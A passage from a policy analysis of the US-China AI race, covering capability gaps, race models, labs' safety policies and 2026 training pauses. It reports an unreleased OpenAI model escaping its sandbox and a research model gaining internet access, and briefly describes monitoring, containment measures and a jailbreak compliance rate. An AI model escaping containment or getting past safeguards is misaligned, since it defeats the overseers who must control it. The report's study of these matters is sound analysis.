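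According to Abiri, Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months while it was assessed. This counts against Sacks's claim, but it also shows that a review can take almost as long as the whole American lead. Most leading Chinese models were later approved in weeks, once the paperwork was standard. A developer can also keep improving a model and train the next one while it waits for approval, so delaying a release by six months does not mean losing six months of research.

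### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, questions the American claim that China is racing for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and for the lasting global dominance it might bring. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race for these things "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying it is plausible that AI will at some point let a leader make its advantage permanent.

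Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not appear to be racing, at least in public. They see less secrecy and less control of technology than in the nuclear arms race. They also note that technology companies do much of the lobbying for a race, and compare this to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, it is much harder to argue that losing the race to China would be worse than the harms that regulation prevents. If China mainly wants useful products and exports, it could take customers from American companies. That would be a real loss, but a small one compared with a biological attack or an AI that nobody can control.

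There is good evidence that China is competing in a broader sense. President Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to take "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called for mastery of advanced chips and basic software. China's ambassador to the United Nations said in 2023 that military AI could change how countries fight wars, though he also urged them not to use it to seek military hegemony. Alibaba's chief executive has said the company's primary objective is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. Liang Wenfeng has long had the same goal for DeepSeek.

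Investment is weaker evidence of a race. According to Abiri, private AI investment in 2024 was $9.3 billion in China and $109 billion in the United States, nearly twelve times as much. The Chinese figure leaves out government money, so it understates the country's total investment, but it does not suggest that private investors were paying for an all-out race.

Alibaba's and DeepSeek's goals show that some Chinese companies want very powerful AI, but they don't show what the government plans. ABC News reported in September 2026 that Chinese leaders have called for both faster development and a global framework to control the risks. That month the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system, and named Claude and GPT as models that could make hacking easier. Beijing could respond to that fear by seeking an agreement or by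 trying to build more powerful AI. Its internal discussions are secret, so outsiders cannot tell which it prefers.

### How talk of a race could start one

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it "may feel compelled to do so" if the American story takes hold. American officials might announce a race and remove rules to win it. Chinese leaders with no plan to build superintelligence first could then fear what the United States would do with it and start a larger program of their own. Americans would take that program as proof that they had been right about the race.

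Claims of near parity could make this more likely in both countries, because Americans hear that they are about to lose and Chinese leaders hear that first place is within reach.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in such a race. The United States might lose it, fear of losing might lead to war, and either country might lose control of its AI. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments could disagree about who is ahead, and both could enter a war expecting to win.

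Their prediction is plausible but difficult to test. In 2018, before most of the American statements in the table, Xi called for China to take the high ground in AI, so China had its own reasons to compete. Export controls have probably alarmed Beijing more than speeches have, because they cut off something Chinese companies need. The American government has also not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Rendall and colleagues cite its approval of H200 chip sales to China as an example.

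### Near parity as a reason to cooperate

Near parity can also be an argument for an agreement to limit dangerous AI development. A country that is far ahead has little reason to accept limits because it expects to win. One that is far behind may worry that limits would keep it behind. When two countries are level, neither can count on winning by rushing, and both would suffer if an AI escaped human control.

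A simple model makes the point. Suppose that the winner of a race gets the whole prize, the loser gets nothing, and the race has a probability r of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A country whose chance of winning is p if there is no catastrophe can expect p × (1 − r) of the prize from racing. Suppose also that an agreement gives each country half the prize and prevents the catastrophe. The country then does better by agreeing if

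r > 1 − 1 / (2p).

The country that is behind always does better by agreeing, so the outcome depends on the leader:

| Leader's chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe above which the leader should agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | Any risk at all |
| 60% | 17% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 44% |

In practice, each government will act on what it believes its chances are. If both think they have a 75% chance of winning, neither will agree unless it puts the risk of catastrophe above a third, even if they are actually level. Accurate measurements that both governments trusted would therefore make an agreement easier to reach.

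The model also assumes that both countries keep their word. If a lead of a few months could decide everything, a country could win by secretly breaking the agreement, and cheating would be most tempting when the two were level. An agreement would need inspections, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would accept enough of them. They also expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, which would be much harder to monitor than large data centers. Governments have not come close to such an agreement. Abiri notes that the only binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, which countries adopted at a 2023 summit on AI safety, was to meet again.

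Sharing safety research requires much less trust. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues propose similarly sharing methods for keeping AI under control with China, since neither country would be safer if the other lost control of its AI.

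## Whether a close rival reduces spending on safety

AI companies decide for themselves how long to test a model and when to stop training it. A company that thinks a rival is just behind may take less care over safety even if no law changes. Theorists have studied this problem since at least 2013, and since 2025 the companies' own policies and pauses have provided some evidence.

### A model of the race

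Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

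A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader wins with safety level s, the follower can expect a value of s(1 − e). To win instead, the follower must set its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of almost s − Δ. It gains by doing this if

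s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ / e.

The leader therefore does best with the highest safety level that gives the follower no reason to undercut it. Armstrong and colleagues give this level as Δ / e, capped at 1.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The follower expects a payoff of 0.3 if the leader wins and could get no more by winning itself. If the lead is only 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 80%.

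The formula measures a lead as a fraction of what a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. If dropping them saved a developer ten months, a seven-month lead would be 0.7 and a three-month lead 0.3. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader would take full precautions with the seven-month lead but not with the three-month one. Nobody knows how much time a real developer could save this way, so the measured gap between American and Chinese models cannot go directly into the formula.

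### When the leader misjudges its lead

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams that know each other's capability know it accurately. Applying their formula to a leader with a mistaken belief goes a step beyond their paper, but it shows how overstated parity could affect safety. Suppose that the true lead is 0.3, enmity is 0.5, and the follower knows the true lead and can see what the leader does:

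| Lead the leader believes it has | Leader's safety level | Who wins | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.6 | Leader | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Follower, with a safety level just under 0.7 | Just over 30% |

A leader that overestimates how close its rival is doubles the risk of disaster and gains nothing, because it would have won anyway. If it underestimates how close the rival is, it takes full precautions and loses to a slightly less careful follower, but the risk of disaster is lower than if it had known the truth.

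### What the rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compare races in which teams know different amounts. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.5:

| Range of possible capabilities | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A wider range makes capability matter more relative to skipping precautions, so the risk falls. Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell when cutting precautions would be worth the risk. The paper's abstract says that danger increases with what the teams know, but in its formulas, when the range is narrow, two teams that know both capabilities are safer than two that each know only their own.

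In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one country is ahead by d after subtracting its precautions, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−md)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, the country's chance of winning is 55% if m is 2 and 99% if m is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which even the smallest lead guarantees victory.

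Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that when capabilities are revealed, countries that learn they are far apart compete less, but countries that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. A false report of near parity probably has only the harmful effect, because it persuades countries that are far apart that they are close.

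The race for the atomic bomb is an example of how uncertainty about a rival can spur development. The United States did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology improves on an existing one, as most new language models do. But American developers have been months ahead of Chinese ones for years without gaining a permanent advantage, which suggests that small leads have not been decisive so far.

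Other work suggests that a smaller gap is not always more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, published by the research organization GovAI, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile follower avoids a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that being behind makes players in a simplified game less careful, which is weak evidence about how companies behave.

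*Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines what would make competitors stop scaling. In a version of its model where danger persists after a company stops, companies respond to how fast the risk is growing rather than how large it already is. A company that already faces a severe risk has little left to protect, so a slightly greater risk does not deter it.

### Releases and testing after R1

Within days of R1's release, Sam Altman posted that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January 2025. But Altman had announced on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that outside safety researchers had tested o3-mini and that OpenAI planned to ship it in about two weeks. R1 therefore cannot explain any haste in those tests.

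In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from several months. People familiar with the testing blamed competition. The competitors the newspaper named were Google, Meta and xAI, all American companies.

The same month, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, suggested another reason for faster testing. OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often than ever, so it needed tests that could keep up. Every model the policy covers goes through automated tests. A group of company leaders can then ask for slower checks, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory studies of biological risks.

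Testing time is an imperfect measure of how careful a developer is, because a few days of automated tests could find more problems than weeks of manual work. But the slower checks are optional, so they are easier to skip when a competitor is about to release a model.

### OpenAI's clause about other developers

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to change its safeguards in response to a competitor. It applies if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. An example of such a capability is giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, provided that it

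- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The reasoning is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm.

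Claims that a rival model has nearly caught up should not be enough to trigger this clause. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival model has the dangerous capability, and a high coding ranking like Kimi K3's would not show that.

The last condition, that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, is weak if the other developer has almost none, because OpenAI could then remove most of its own and still meet it. Open-weight models make this a practical concern, since users can remove their safeguards cheaply. The main limit on OpenAI is therefore the requirement not to increase the overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it.

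### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic dropped a safety promise because of competition. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that approach in February with a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. The new policy also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

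Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In its policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

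Armstrong and colleagues' model offers a way to test this argument. Suppose again that enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, but that the leader now promises complete safety whatever its rivals do. With only one follower, the promise makes the world safer, because the follower wins with a safety level of almost 0.7, compared with the 0.6 the leader would otherwise have chosen. But if a third team is only 0.05 behind the second, those two race each other and the winner's safety level falls to 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, so the leader's promise raises the risk of disaster from 40% to 90%.

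Anthropic's argument is sound if several less careful developers are close to one another, as they arguably were in 2026. The model also leaves out Anthropic's claim that a developer that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research. But almost any company could use the same argument to justify continuing, and Anthropic gained commercially from the change.

By dropping the promise, Anthropic showed that it considered competition a good enough reason to give up a commitment that would have put it at the greatest disadvantage when a rival was close. This does not show that the company spent less on safety.

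### What safety measures cost

The best way to test whether a close rival reduces spending on safety would be to compare each company's safety budget before and after its rivals caught up, but the policies and announcements of OpenAI and Anthropic describe procedures and pauses rather than budgets. Even a budget would be hard to interpret, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its sales.

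OpenAI uses other AI systems to watch its models' tool use for behavior such as unauthorized access or data theft. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched, though the share varies a lot between tasks.

Twenty percent sounds expensive, but it would cost OpenAI little of its lead. Even if monitoring added 20% to everything the company does with its chips, the formula used earlier for export controls implies a delay of

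12 × ln 1.2 / ln 13.8 ≈ 0.8 months,

or about 25 days. The true delay should be shorter, because OpenAI monitors only some of its work. A rival three months behind is therefore a poor excuse for not monitoring models, although one three weeks behind might be a real temptation.

OpenAI also wrote that stronger security in its research systems had come at "great cost" and delayed its work, but gave no amount.

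### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training in the second half of 2026, when several companies had models near the frontier. This suggests that a close rival does not always lead developers to neglect safety.

| Company | When | What it paused | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | A security incident and signs of a model's dangerous hacking ability |
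| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of alignment and security |

OpenAI announced its first pause 33 days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, when talk of Chinese parity was at its height. It cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

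The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, so in pausing, the company was partly following a rule it had written 16 months earlier. Some training and testing of Astra continued during the pause under stricter security. After the two-week pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, but it launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

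OpenAI stopped after new evidence that its models had become more dangerous, although its competitors had not fallen further behind. This timing fits the finding in *Racing to Ruin* that growing risk is what slows a race.

After the second pause, OpenAI made some of its precautions permanent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described how the company contains models during research, monitors them when employees use them, and protects against misuse after release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Unlike a temporary pause, these measures continue to slow work every day, so they are somewhat better evidence that the company was willing to give up speed.

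Anthropic's delay is a different kind of evidence, because Amodei said that no actual or suspected incident had prompted it. Lotz (2026) reported the delay on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the main passage, in which Amodei says the company wanted time to improve its models' alignment and protect their weights from theft.

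A reader of that post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its chips for later stages of training in the meantime. Outsiders cannot easily tell. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a false announcement.

The delay may also have done little to slow Anthropic. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group's model predicts that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, then use them in the delayed run.

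Lifland thinks another of Anthropic's measures matters more, an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. The group's model predicts that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a company can announce a long pause and lose little of its lead.

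### How safety can help a company compete

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every precaution makes a team slower. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that precautions can also help a company compete. He says that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks new employees to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the same practices, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top".

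If Amodei is right, a close rival could make a company more careful, because the two compete for the same researchers and customers. He is describing his own company's strategy, though, and gives no figures for how often it has worked. He also accepts that competition can reduce safety, and that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

### American and Chinese rivals

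Amodei compared the six-week delay with typical leads in the industry, writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one. By his figures, Anthropic therefore risked much more against American companies than against Chinese ones.

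Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the same conclusion, because the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the nearest rival. But they assume that all teams have the same enmity. If enmity varied, a distant but hostile rival might limit safety more than a close and friendly one. A leader 0.1 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 0.2 could choose a safety level of 0.5. A second rival, 0.3 behind the leader and with an enmity of 0.9, would lower that to about 0.33.

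The companies' actions suggest that they worried more about one another than about Chinese rivals. Kaplan spoke of "competitors" without naming a country, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, doing so five months before K3 made a Chinese model look so close. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription, so it may have had less to lose than usual by slowing down.

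By December OpenAI was proposing that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards work before crossing those thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had warned in October that it would be difficult to get every frontier developer to agree on how to slow down.

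Chinese competition matters more for how long such an agreement could last. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", a reason that would still apply if every American company agreed to stop. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic felt able to delay because Chinese companies had begun to fall behind as distillation became harder. The measured gap does not support this, since Kimi K3.1 Pro had narrowed it only weeks earlier.

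Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. On that view, it hardly matters whether the lead is three months or nine, because neither is long enough without an agreement with China. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, but he wants to keep American export controls in place.

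## Whether overstated parity distorted US decisions in 2025

The Trump administration made several major decisions about AI in 2025, while newspapers were reporting that China had caught up or nearly so. A critic who thinks exaggerated reports distorted one of those decisions has to show three things:

1. China was further behind than people believed.
2. The officials who made the decision held that mistaken belief.
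3. They would have decided differently if they had known the true gap.

### The gap during 2025

Officials in 2025 did not have the scores Epoch AI has since calculated for that year's models. The table uses those scores to estimate how far the best Chinese model trailed American models on the relevant dates. Each figure comes from interpolating between the release dates of the American models that scored just below and just above the Chinese model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

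| Date in 2025 | Event | Best Chinese model (ECI) | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January | The day before R1 | DeepSeek V3 (133.1) | 6 |
| 28 January | The day after Nvidia's record loss | DeepSeek R1 (139.7) | 3 |
| 9 April | License requirement for the H20 | DeepSeek R1 (139.7) | 5 |
| 10 June | David Sacks's "very close race" | DeepSeek R1-0528 (142.0) | 6 |
| Mid-July | H20 reversal, shortly before the AI Action Plan | DeepSeek R1-0528 (142.0) | 7 |
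| 30 September | CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp (145.0) | 6 |
| Early December | H200 approval | DeepSeek V3.2 (146.5) | 8 |

The alarm in January had a basis, since R1 roughly halved the gap in a day. But Google and OpenAI released stronger models that spring, and the gap soon returned to its earlier size. The first Chinese model to pass OpenAI's o1 on this index was one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, on 25 July, seven months after o1 came out. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was the first to pass o3, in January 2026, nine months after o3's release. These estimates are rough, and Epoch's margin of error for R1-0528 alone means the gap in June could have been anywhere from four and a half to seven months.

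R1 scored between OpenAI's o1-preview (135.8), released in September 2024, and the full o1 (142.7), released that December. The margins of error for R1 and o1 do not quite overlap, so o1 was probably the better model overall. Some early users had thought so in January. *On DeepSeek's r1* called R1 "a notch below o1" and further behind o1 Pro, a more expensive version. The journalist who tested R1 for Understanding AI found it better than o1-preview but not as good as o1 Pro.

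OpenAI had also announced o3 a month before R1 came out, although it didn't release the model until April. The released version scored seven points higher than R1. The January claim that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's best released model was therefore slightly wrong, and the conclusion that it had matched everything OpenAI could do was much further from the truth.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

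The AI Action Plan told CAISI, the government's AI testing center, to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. In September 2025, CAISI reported on R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, comparing them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies. CAISI later published these percentages of tasks solved:

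| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
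| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on all eight tests. The difference was about one point on MMLU-Pro but at least 30 on both cybersecurity tests.

CAISI also disputed DeepSeek's reputation for low cost. One American model did about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro the next year, however, it was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. When testers used a common trick to get around the models' safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models had still spread quickly, with downloads up nearly 1,000%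 since January.

The Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed "that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The scores support his claim for cybersecurity and, less strongly, for software. They are little help in judging the gap in January, because GPT-5 came out almost seven months after R1. A fairer comparison is between R1-0528 and Opus 4, which came out six days apart in May. R1-0528 was ahead in science and on both mathematics tests, but 22 points behind on software repair and 31 behind on CVE-Bench.

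CAISI also tested models from only one Chinese company, DeepSeek. In Epoch AI's data from around the end of 2025, Alibaba's best Qwen3 model scored almost seven points higher than DeepSeek's V3.1. A reader who treated DeepSeek's results as representative of China would probably have thought China was further behind than it was.

### What officials said they believed

| Date | Official | Statement | Gap on Epoch's index |
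|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2025 | David Sacks | The US has "a three and six month lead" | 3 months |
| 10 June 2025 | David Sacks | "Maybe they're 3-6 months" behind | 6 months |
| 30 September 2025 | Howard Lutnick | DeepSeek is "trailing far behind" | 6 months |
| January 2026 | Donald Trump | "We're leading China by a lot" | 9 months |
| 2026, after leaving his White House post | David Sacks | "Only six to nine months ahead" | 5 to 9 months, depending on the date |

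None of the estimates put China level with the US. Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, gave the first one in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He called DeepSeek's R1 comparable to OpenAI's o1, "which came out about four months ago". But four months earlier OpenAI had released only o1-preview, which was weaker than R1. Sacks understated the gap by comparing R1 with a slightly better model, and overstated it by dating that model too early. These errors roughly canceled out, so his estimate of a four-month lag was about right.

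By June the same estimate was slightly out of date. *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (Alper, 2025) reported that Sacks gave the estimate while warning against too much regulation. According to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*, the White House then clarified that he meant models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Some outlets reported only the lower figure. Zuhair wrote on the hardware site Wccftech that Sacks had suggested China was just three months from parity.

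In March 2025, the Washington think tank CSIS called it "unrealistic" to expect a US lead over China of more than a year or two, according to *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S* (Lim, 2025). In May, Sam Altman told senators that the United States was ahead but China was not far behind.

These public remarks may not reflect what the officials believed. Sacks was arguing against regulation and Lutnick was celebrating American dominance, so each had a reason to choose his description. Classified assessments may also have given them a different view. But if these statements reflect what they thought, the officials did not share the mistake made in the headlines. Sacks's range was at most a few months too low in 2025, and if Lutnick and Trump were wrong, they overestimated the lead.

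### The chip decisions

China fell further behind between April 2025, when the administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, and July, when it allowed them again. Sacks's public estimate of the gap was the same in January and June, so it is a poor explanation for the change in policy.

Trade bargaining explains the timing better. Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. Jensen Huang had also been lobbying for the sales, and some officials already favored exporting more chips. Zuhair quotes Sacks defending the decision to withdraw Biden's diffusion rule, which would have limited chip exports, by saying that diffusion "should be a good word". Sacks feared that if American companies could not sell abroad, Huawei would win those customers, as it had won Gulf customers for its telecom equipment. PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes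 Jen-Hsun* reports that at the same event he played down the need for stricter rules on American chips despite fears of smuggling.

Claims of near parity may have helped the case for selling H20 chips to China by making export controls look useless. But overstated parity probably did not cause the decision to sell, because an official who learned that China was seven months behind instead of three would have had less to fear from selling it an older chip.

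The approval of the more powerful H200 in December fits the theory even less well. Lutnick had said ten weeks before the approval that DeepSeek was far behind, and Trump said a few weeks after it that America was leading by a lot. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, responded that the lead "isn't cozy" and that experts put it at months. If a mistaken belief about the gap affected the decision, it was more likely overconfidence, since a president who thinks his lead is safe has less reason to withhold chips. But the money for the Treasury and Huang's access to Trump are enough to explain the approval without a mistaken belief.

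People who agreed that China was close to the US in AI also disagreed about chips. In October, Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025) quoted Sacks calling himself "a China hawk" in reply to critics who wanted a harder line.

### The AI Action Plan

The administration had chosen its general direction on AI before DeepSeek became famous. Trump had already revoked Biden's safety order, and at first he left in place another Biden order meant to speed up data center construction. So two of the plan's main themes, removing rules and building infrastructure, had support before investors reacted to R1.

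Sacks's later statements are a rough test of whether the size of the gap mattered. In 2025 he said that China was three to six months behind and that the United States could not afford heavy regulation. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he put the lead at six to nine months and again said that strict regulation could make the United States lose the race, because "every month counts". His conclusion stayed the same even though his estimate of the lead had grown by at least half.

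Some supporters of racing believe that even a small lead could become permanent, a view Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. They will want to hurry whether the lead is three months or a year.

DeepSeek may still have made the plan more urgent and made it easier to win support for it. Sacks told Fox News that American companies had become "complacent" and had not realized how close the Chinese were. The instruction to evaluate Chinese models also looks like a response to DeepSeek. It was sensible because it gave officials evidence to check their beliefs against. Overstated claims of parity probably affected the plan's tone more than its policies.

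### The push for American open models

DeepSeek's influence is clearest in the American effort to promote open-weight models, which the Action Plan encouraged. Soon after R1 came out, CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* proposed tax credits for private investment in open-source AI. But this policy didn't rest on an overstated claim, because China was ahead in open models.

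On Epoch's index, R1 was almost nine points above Microsoft's Phi-4, the best American open-weight model at the time. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August, its larger version scored one point above R1 and four below Alibaba's best Qwen3 model, released 11 days earlier. In CAISI's results, V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight tests and lost only in cybersecurity.

The case for the policy also depended on more than scores. *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"*, by Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing models, argues that R1 mattered less for its strength than for being a model others could download, study and build on. R1 became the most liked model in the site's history. Officials who worried that the world's developers would build on Chinese models had good reason to, and a more accurate estimate of the gap between the best closed models and the best Chinese ones would not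 have removed that worry.

### Whether Washington overreacted

Analysts who say Washington overreacted mostly object to the idea of a race, and few dispute the measurements. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions the belief that whoever builds artificial general intelligence first will win for good. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the term oversimplifies what each country wants. These criticisms would be just as strong if the two countries' models were equal.

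Others think Americans had been too relaxed. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* says R1 showed that the gap was much narrower than people had assumed, and that governments and companies have little incentive to disclose their progress or difficulties. A former intelligence official told The Cipher Brief that the danger begins once Chinese models are "good enough", so a lead in capability may offer less protection than it seems.

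There is also a case that people judged the gap about right. The 2.7% gap in Stanford's AI Index is weak support for this, but the experts PolitiFact consulted estimated it at a matter of months.

The third view best describes Sacks's estimates. The first better describes investors and newspapers, many of whom treated a three-month gap as no gap and took little notice when it widened again. The second is right for anyone who had assumed before R1 that China was years behind.

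### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles much faster than the United States. The Soviets tested one successfully in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. As a presidential candidate in 1960, John F. Kennedy said the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in these weapons.

The forecasts below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, and the 1961 estimates come from documents published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

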